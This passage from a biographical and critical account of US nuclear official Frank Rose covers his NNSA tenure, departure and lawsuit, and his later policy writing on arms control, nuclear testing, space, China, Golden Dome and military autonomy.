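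Rose told the committee that most of the NNSA's facilities were more than 40 years old and that nearly 30 per cent dated from the Manhattan Project. Congress had ordered the agency to cut its backlog of overdue maintenance by at least 30 per cent by 2025. Rose said he would prioritise reducing that backlog, disposing of contaminated buildings and simplifying the construction of non-nuclear ones, but he gave no figures of his own.

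The pit programme shows how hard it is to renew such places. Los Alamos has to replace old equipment in a working plutonium building. GAO found that the work fell behind partly because the NNSA prioritised finishing the first pit, and partly because it had trouble buying gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets in which workers handle radioactive material.

Rose also wanted the United States to enrich uranium for its weapons programme again. The immediate need was for tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that boosts the power of warheads. Tritium decays, so the NNSA has to keep making more, which it does in a civilian power reactor in Tennessee. American policy requires that reactor's fuel to be free of "peaceful use obligations", which are promises to foreign suppliers that neither the uranium nor the technology that enriched it will be used for weapons. The last American plant able to supply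 such fuel closed in 2013.

Since then the NNSA has diluted highly enriched uranium from its existing stock, which it cannot replace. Rose said this would provide enough fuel until 2044. He supported building a new enrichment capability but left the choice of technology to a study then under way. The 2044 deadline left far more room for delay than the deadline for pits.

Rose's firmest technical answer to the committee was that the United States could keep its warheads safe and reliable without nuclear explosive tests. He was relying on stockpile stewardship, the programme in which scientists assess warheads through computation and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. He wrote that the directors of the three laboratories had certified the stockpile for 23 years and found no need to resume underground tests. The directors repeat their judgment every year because it covers only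 the present. Rose has also discussed testing in articles since leaving office.

The committee also asked about two of the programme's main tools. Rose thought the NNSA's supercomputers should continue to serve mainly stockpile stewardship, although he accepted they had other uses. The National Ignition Facility at Livermore uses lasers to compress tiny fuel capsules until they undergo fusion, the reaction that provides much of a modern warhead's power. When Rose called the facility "essential", it had not yet achieved ignition, in which the fuel releases more energy than the lasers deliver to it. The laboratory achieved ignition in December 2022, during his tenure.

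### Cyber security, staffing and outreach abroad

According to his official Department of Energy biography, Rose led work on cyber security, workforce development and staffing, and international outreach. These assignments are better evidence of his responsibilities than the agency's overall record, but they do not show what he achieved, because the biography mentions no agreements he reached, security measures he introduced or staffing targets.

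Outreach abroad fitted Rose's diplomatic experience. In his answers to the committee, he had listed North Korea, Iran and poorly secured nuclear material among the greatest unmet needs in nonproliferation. However, a separate deputy administrator ran the NNSA's nonproliferation programmes.

Rose had promised to review whether the agency had enough people with the right skills, and to recruit at universities. The nuclear complex was growing before he arrived. Los Alamos was hiring about 1,200 people a year in 2021, both to expand and to replace workers nearing retirement. Those people worked for the contractor that ran the laboratory, so their numbers are a poor measure of Rose's own work on the federal workforce.

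In February 2025, after Rose and Hruby had left, the Trump administration dismissed between 300 and 400 of the NNSA's federal employees and then tried to recall them, according to Fortune (2025). Hruby warned that many would never return and that training for such jobs can take 18 months or longer.

### Departure and lawsuit

ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA No. 2 Rose to leave agency* (2024) reported on 28 March 2024 that Rose would leave. On 8 April, Lippman's Politico report *Sexual harassment allegations made against top Biden nuclear official* (2024) cited unnamed current and former officials who said that the Energy Department had opened an internal inquiry into complaints about Rose's workplace conduct. Hruby had praised Rose in a memo to staff about his departure. Rose left at the end of April, and Corey Hinderstein, the head of the nonproliferation programmes, became acting deputy on 6 May,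 according to ExchangeMonitor's *Hinderstein is acting NNSA No. 2* (2024).

Rose sued the department and the NNSA, arguing that they had forced him to retire without telling him the details of the allegations or letting him respond. The government says he left voluntarily, according to *Trump's DOJ Defends a Removal Trump's Rules Forbade* (Parlato, 2026), an article sympathetic to Rose. In January 2026 Judge Paul Friedman, of the federal district court in Washington, let Rose proceed with claims that the government had damaged his reputation and career without due process, as Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2026) and Rose's lawyers at Offit Kurman (2026) reported. He rejected a broader claim that the government's conduct was so extreme that no procedure could have made it constitutional. He found the surviving claims plausible as Rose had stated them, but did not decide whether the workplace allegations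 or Rose's account were true. In July the case was heading into discovery, when each side must give the other its evidence.

### Should the NNSA be independent?

In April 2026, Rose and Franklin Miller, a former senior official at the Pentagon and the National Security Council, called for taking the NNSA out of the Energy Department and making it a stand-alone agency that reports directly to the president. They made the case in a Breaking Defense article, *President Trump should secure America's nuclear future*.

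They mainly argue that nuclear weapons get too little attention in a department known for energy and climate policy, even though defence makes up 76 per cent of its 2027 budget request. They also say that Congress designed the NNSA to look after an existing stockpile, and that over 25 years the agency became better at avoiding risk than at producing weapons. They credit the current administrator, Brandon Williams, with starting to change that culture, but think the underlying problem is in the department above him.

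Rose had sounded different in 2021, when the committee asked whether he would change the NNSA's organisation. He replied that he would build on its recent progress in management, and wrote that the agency could succeed only if its leaders had a strong working relationship with the energy secretary. A nominee for a job in the department was unlikely to propose that the agency leave it, so the contrast does not prove that he changed his mind. By 2026 he had worked under the arrangement. He was also suing the department, which the article doesn't mention. That is a reason to read his criticism with some care, but the argument does not depend on his personal experience.

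In the article, Miller and Rose wrongly describe the agencies that ran the weapons programme before 1977 as having no other mission. The first, the Atomic Energy Commission, also promoted civilian nuclear power and, for most of its existence, regulated it. Its successor funded research into many kinds of energy. The United States built its Cold War arsenal under these agencies, so mixed duties alone cannot explain the NNSA's delays.

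The Energy Department has not obviously underfunded the NNSA, either. The agency's budget grew by more than half in the five years to 2021, when it reached $20 billion, and the administration requested $30 billion for 2026. The fight that preceded Gordon-Hagerty's resignation supports the claim that the department and the agency compete over budgets. But the known causes of the pit delays include poor planning and late equipment, and a new agency would inherit those problems.

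The best-known case against independence comes from the Mies–Augustine panel, on which Miller himself served. Congress set up the panel, led by a retired admiral and a former head of Lockheed Martin, to examine how the government ran the nuclear weapons complex. Its 2014 report, *A New Foundation for the Nuclear Enterprise*, agreed that semi-autonomy had failed but recommended putting the NNSA fully back under the energy secretary and renaming the department the Department of Energy and Nuclear Security. The panel argued that more autonomy would cut the weapons programme off from a cabinet secretary who could fight for it. Miller and Rose answer that having the NNSA report to the president would make responsibility clearer. However, a president has much less time than a secretary to supervise a construction project, and the article does not explain who would do that work.

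Miller and Rose also support a smaller reform, which would move decisions about the NNSA's funding to the defence appropriations subcommittees. The armed services committees authorise the NNSA's programmes, but the subcommittees that fund it also fund civilian energy and water projects. A congressional commission on nuclear strategy, whose members included Miller, recommended the change. Congress could make it without creating a new agency, and it would address the complaint about competition with domestic programmes more directly than moving the NNSA would.

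## Policy work outside government: Brookings and the years since 2024

When Rose and Miller wrote that article, Rose was running a consultancy, his third main job outside government since 2017. Outside government he was free to argue for his own views instead of defending each administration's policy, as he had to do as an official. He argued for them in congressional testimony and in articles on nuclear weapons, space, missile defence and, much more briefly, military AI.

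### Aerospace, Brookings and Chevalier

In July 2017, six months after leaving the State Department, Rose joined the Aerospace Corporation as principal director and chief of government relations. The corporation is a federally funded research centre that focuses on military and intelligence uses of space, according to Lawfare's biography of Rose. He stayed for eight months, and there is no public account of his work there.

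In March 2018, Rose joined Brookings, a Washington think tank, as a senior fellow. He later became co-director of its Center for Security, Strategy, and Technology, according to LittleSis, an online database of influential people. He held a residency at Germany's Robert Bosch Academy in 2019. Brookings takes no institutional positions, so the views he published there were his own.

Rose started Chevalier Strategic Advisors in July 2024, three months after leaving the NNSA. According to his résumé, he advises clients on subjects including nuclear modernisation, missile defence and space security. The Lowy Institute's author page describes the firm's focus as "the intersection of geopolitics and defence technology".

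He also writes about these subjects, and in June 2025 he urged Congress to buy more missile interceptors under multi-year contracts and to spend more on laser weapons. The author note described Chevalier as a firm specialising in geopolitics and national security, but didn't mention that he advises clients on missile defence or name any of them. Readers therefore can't tell whether a client would gain from his recommendations. There is no evidence that one did, and Rose held many of his current views before he had any clients.

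### New weapons in exchange for treaties

At Brookings, Rose argued that arms control and nuclear modernisation depended on each other politically. Modernisation meant replacing the triad of ageing submarines, bombers and land-based missiles that carry American warheads.

Rose based the argument of *Two halves of the same walnut*, which Brookings published in August 2018, on the Senate's 2010 vote on New START. The treaty needed 67 votes, and the Democrats had 59. Republicans wanted money for modernisation in return for the missing votes. The Obama administration promised to renew the triad and to spend $85 billion over ten years on the Energy Department's nuclear infrastructure, and the Senate approved the treaty by 71 to 26.

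Rose thought Democrats had needed the bargain too. Congress had cancelled the George W. Bush administration's two main nuclear weapons projects, and he attributed this partly to the administration's apparent indifference to arms control. He told Trump officials that extending New START would help keep Democratic votes for modernisation. He warned supporters of arms control, many of whom wanted to cancel some of the new weapons, that Republican support for treaties would probably collapse if they succeeded.

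New START has expired, so Rose's first warning is now being tested. The executive branch has raised its goals for making plutonium pits, but Rose's prediction was about Democrats in Congress, and the administration's plans don't indicate how they will vote.

### The case to Democrats

Rose and Benjamin Bahney, an analyst of modern strategic conflict, made the military case for the new weapons in *Reassuring Allies and Strengthening Strategic Stability* (2019). They wrote the article for the website War on the Rocks that April, soon after Democrats took control of the House.

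Rose and Bahney's central concern was extended deterrence, the American promise to protect allies with nuclear weapons. Allies must believe the promise, and Trump had given them reasons to doubt it. Rose and Bahney therefore favoured weapons that allies and enemies could see, including a new bomber, the B-21, and a new nuclear cruise missile for bombers to carry. The bombs that the United States keeps for use by NATO aircraft are harder to use than a cruise missile, because a pilot must fly through modern air defences to get directly above the target. They also supported new submarines and a new land-based missile.

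Some arms control advocates objected that the cruise missile would make a surprise attack possible. Rose and Bahney replied by quoting Gottemoeller's point that an enemy can see bombers being readied and a president can call them back. This is a good defence of bombers but a weaker defence of the missile, which nobody can recall after launch.

Prominent Democrats also wanted to scrap the land-based missiles as unnecessary and destabilising. Rose and Bahney gave three reasons to keep them:

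- an enemy would have to attack targets across the whole country to destroy them;
- they can strike anywhere at very short notice;
- they are insurance in case an enemy learns to find American submarines.

These reasons answer the charge that the missiles are unnecessary, but not the charge that they are destabilising. Because an enemy knows where the silos are, a president who receives warning of an attack has only minutes to launch the missiles or risk losing them, and the warning may be false.

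Rose and Bahney sided with the Democrats on one point: they thought the additional low-yield submarine warheads the Trump administration wanted were unnecessary, since the new cruise missile and an updated bomb would be enough. Adam Smith, the new chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said such a weapon "brings us no advantage and it is dangerously escalating", according to Politico's *Democrats going nuclear to rein in Donald Trump’s arms build-up*.

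They disagreed again over a pledge never to use nuclear weapons first. Supporters said it would reduce the risk of a war started by miscalculation. Rose and Bahney replied that the Obama administration had twice considered such a pledge and rejected it, partly because Britain, France, Japan and South Korea were worried. They also quoted an Australian strategist, Paul Dibb, who had suggested that Australia might have to reconsider its own nuclear option if it could no longer rely on the United States. This is decent evidence that a pledge would alarm allies. But the article doesn't compare this risk with the danger of miscalculation, so readers who worry more about accidental war than about alarming allies have little reason to change their minds.

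### Space, and whether to work with China

Rose continued to argue for norms of behaviour in space after the European code of conduct failed. In *Safeguarding the Heavens* (2018), he called for both bilateral and multilateral norms. In March 2019 he told the House science committee that such rules should also involve commercial operators.

Rose (2019) began that testimony, *America in space*, with orbital debris. The United States was tracking more than 20,000 objects of at least 10 centimetres, of which only about 1,800 were working satellites. As many as 600,000 other pieces were too small to track but could still do serious damage. Rose attributed about a third of the debris in low orbit to two events, a Chinese anti-satellite test in 2007 and a collision between a Russian and an American commercial satellite in 2009. Private companies were about to make these orbits more crowded. American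 regulators had just approved SpaceX's plan for more than 7,000 satellites, and Rose wondered whether foreign regulators were paying as much attention to the risk.

Rose supported Trump's decision to move the job of warning satellite operators about collisions from the Pentagon to the Commerce Department. He argued that a civilian agency would find it easier to work with companies and foreign governments, but that a careless transfer could interrupt the warnings.

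His most contested recommendation was that the committee review whether the federal law restricting NASA's work with China was too strict. The law prevented NASA from working directly with China unless the agency certified that there was no security risk. Rose acknowledged the main objection, that the Chinese military controls the country's civil space programme and could benefit from any joint project. In reply he cited the 1975 Apollo–Soyuz mission, in which American and Soviet spacecraft docked in orbit. Krepon had written that fears of harm to the American programme proved "overdrawn" and that the mission began a habit of cooperation that continued on the International Space Station.

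One successful mission with a different rival is a weak argument for relaxing the law, but Rose wanted only a few selected civil projects, practical work on debris and regular talks about security. He had some experience with the last two. In 2015 the US and Chinese governments set up a direct link for collision warnings, which until then had gone through China's foreign ministry. In 2016 he and a Chinese counterpart chaired the first US–China Space Security Talks. The two sides met again that December, but as far as Rose could tell, the Trump administration had not continued the talks.

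### China's nuclear forces

In 2019 the first Trump administration proposed bringing China into nuclear arms control. Rose agreed with the aim but thought the administration had done almost nothing to prepare for it. In the Brookings paper *Bringing China into the fold on arms control and strategic stability issues*, he recommended a mixture of "deterrence and dialogue". To strengthen deterrence, he proposed modernising the American nuclear triad, protecting satellites and computer networks, and adding conventional missiles in Asia. He also proposed small steps towards dialogue, such as advance notice of missile launches and an invitation for Chinese officials to observe a New START inspection, which is no longer possible because the treaty has expired.

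*The China Arms Control Scam* (2020), a post on the American politics blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, called the case for including China "basically a scam to kill existing arms control agreements". This is a serious objection to making Chinese participation a condition for extending New START, but it does not apply to Rose. He wanted the treaty extended and wrote that including China in it was impractical because its arsenal was so much smaller.

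China's nuclear buildup has undercut Rose's 2019 judgment of its intentions. He wrote that year that there was "no evidence" that China wanted more than a minimum deterrent, a force just large enough to retaliate, or that it sought to match the United States. In the same article he quoted the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, who expected China to at least double its stockpile within a decade. China reached that level well before the decade was up. By Rose's own later figures, its stockpile grew from roughly 200 warheads in 2018 to about 600 in 2025. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates the arsenal at about 620 warheads, with more in production.

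He had added, though, that China could afford a large expansion and would decide based on whether it thought its forces could survive an American first strike. He expected it to watch American missile defences especially closely. By 2025 he was describing China as a "peer" nuclear power alongside Russia, and in April 2026 Miller and Rose wrote that it was "racing" to build a far larger force. Neither article mentions his earlier view.

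### Against nuclear tests

In late October 2025, Trump announced on social media that he had ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis". Rose responded in Just Security with *Trump's Nuclear Testing Remark Was a Signal — Not a Strategy*, in which he refers to his time as assistant secretary of state and as the NNSA's principal deputy administrator.

Rose argued that the United States had no technical or strategic reason to resume explosive nuclear tests, which it last carried out in September 1992. He noted that Trump might have meant missile tests, which are routine. For his technical argument, Rose relied on stockpile stewardship, as he had in his 2021 answers to the Senate. He added that the United States was developing the W93, its first new warhead since the 1980s, without explosive tests. The W93 is weaker evidence than he suggests, because scientists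 have not yet certified a finished weapon. The long record of certifying existing warheads supports his argument better.

Rose's strategic argument was that Russia and China would follow an American test with their own and that allies would divide over it. Preparing the Nevada site would probably take years and draw money and staff away from modernisation.

In *Foreign Affairs* in 2024, Robert O'Brien, a national security adviser in Trump's first term, called for a return to explosive nuclear testing. Rose mentions this but does not discuss O'Brien's reasons. Rose's best response to supporters of testing draws on statements from within the administration. Trump's nominee to lead US Strategic Command had told senators he was "absolutely confident" in the arsenal's reliability, and the energy secretary had said there were no plans for explosive tests.

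### Golden Dome

Golden Dome is Trump's plan for a missile defence system covering the whole United States. Unlike the existing system, it is also meant to stop Russian and Chinese missiles. The plan includes interceptors in orbit, which could in theory hit a missile soon after launch, while its engines are still burning.

In *Nine steps to make Golden Dome a true success*, Rose (2025) supported much of the programme: better sensors, a new ground-based interceptor and closer work with allies. He also wanted the United States to develop ways to disable North Korean and Iranian missiles before launch, such as cyber attacks. But he held that homeland defence should stay limited to small threats, and that the threat of nuclear retaliation should continue to deter Russia and China. He favoured research on orbital interceptors but opposed deploying them until the government had studied the cost,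 the debris and the likely reaction of other states.

This was consistent with his assurance to Russia, when he was an official, that American defences did not threaten its arsenal. A system built to stop Russian missiles would contradict that assurance. In 2019 he had also written that American missile defence was probably the main reason China had begun to put several warheads on some of its missiles.

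Critics challenged both the plan's supporters and its sceptics. *Does the Golden Dome Create Strategic Instability or an Opportunity*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the United States should base its security on "superiority" rather than on the hope that Russia and China will stop expanding their forces. In *Dome of Delusion*, Moric (2025) objects to the many costs of ballistic missile defence itself, which Rose largely considers justified.

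One strong point in favour of superiority is that American restraint did not prevent China's build-up. China tripled its arsenal while American homeland defence was still aimed at small threats. Rose could answer that China was preparing for the defences it expected, and that Golden Dome would confirm its fears. Nobody outside the Chinese leadership can say which explanation is right. Rose's advice on orbital interceptors doesn't depend on the answer, since the doubts about cost and technology would remain.

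His first recommendation addressed a more immediate problem, which was that wars in Ukraine and the Middle East had used up interceptors faster than factories could replace them. He returned to the subject after the war against Iran, which he said had depleted American stocks again, according to the summary on Defense One's author page.

### Military AI and autonomy

Rose has published little about military AI, but in that work he favours faster deployment. He is not known to have proposed limits on autonomous weapons.

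Rose wrote *Beyond submarines* for the Lowy Institute in September 2025. The article is about AUKUS, the security pact between Australia, Britain and the United States. Pillar I of the pact is to provide Australia with nuclear-powered submarines. Pillar II covers shared work on other advanced technology, and Rose thought it could become the partnership's "true legacy". He wanted the three governments to "urgently prioritise the development and deployment" of autonomous systems at sea and in the air. The article's summary promises military advantages within the decade and mentions no restrictions on how the systems would work.

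The governments have since moved in that direction. On 30 May 2026 they announced the first major joint project under Pillar II, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *AUKUS Launches First Pillar II Signature Project in Undersea Autonomy*. The project will develop common equipment to help each country's uncrewed submarines navigate, detect and attack, with the first deliveries due in 2027. There is no evidence that Rose's article influenced the decision.

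The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and Escalation Risks in AUKUS Pillar II* argues for pairing speed with rules. It recommends that governments agree on basic norms for notification, transparency and de-escalation, especially under water, and that they report incidents involving autonomous vessels. The danger is that one side misreads what another's uncrewed vessel is doing. These measures resemble the voluntary rules Rose supported for satellites, but that support is not evidence that he would accept them for autonomous weapons.

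Rose's other explicit proposal is in the Golden Dome article, where he called for "autonomous AI interceptors" as well as lasers and microwave weapons, because defenders often spend far more on an interceptor than the attacker spent on the drone it destroys. He wanted these weapons in service by the 2028 fiscal year. He did not discuss how much control a person should have over whether an interceptor fires, or what should happen if it picked the wrong target.

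Before that, Rose mentioned AI in his work only in passing. In 2019 he and Bahney listed Chinese investment in AI among the things that might one day make American submarines easier to find, but admitted that the risk was hard to measure. His Brookings writing on norms was about space, and the "emerging technologies" he wanted to discuss with China that year were anti-satellite and cyber weapons.
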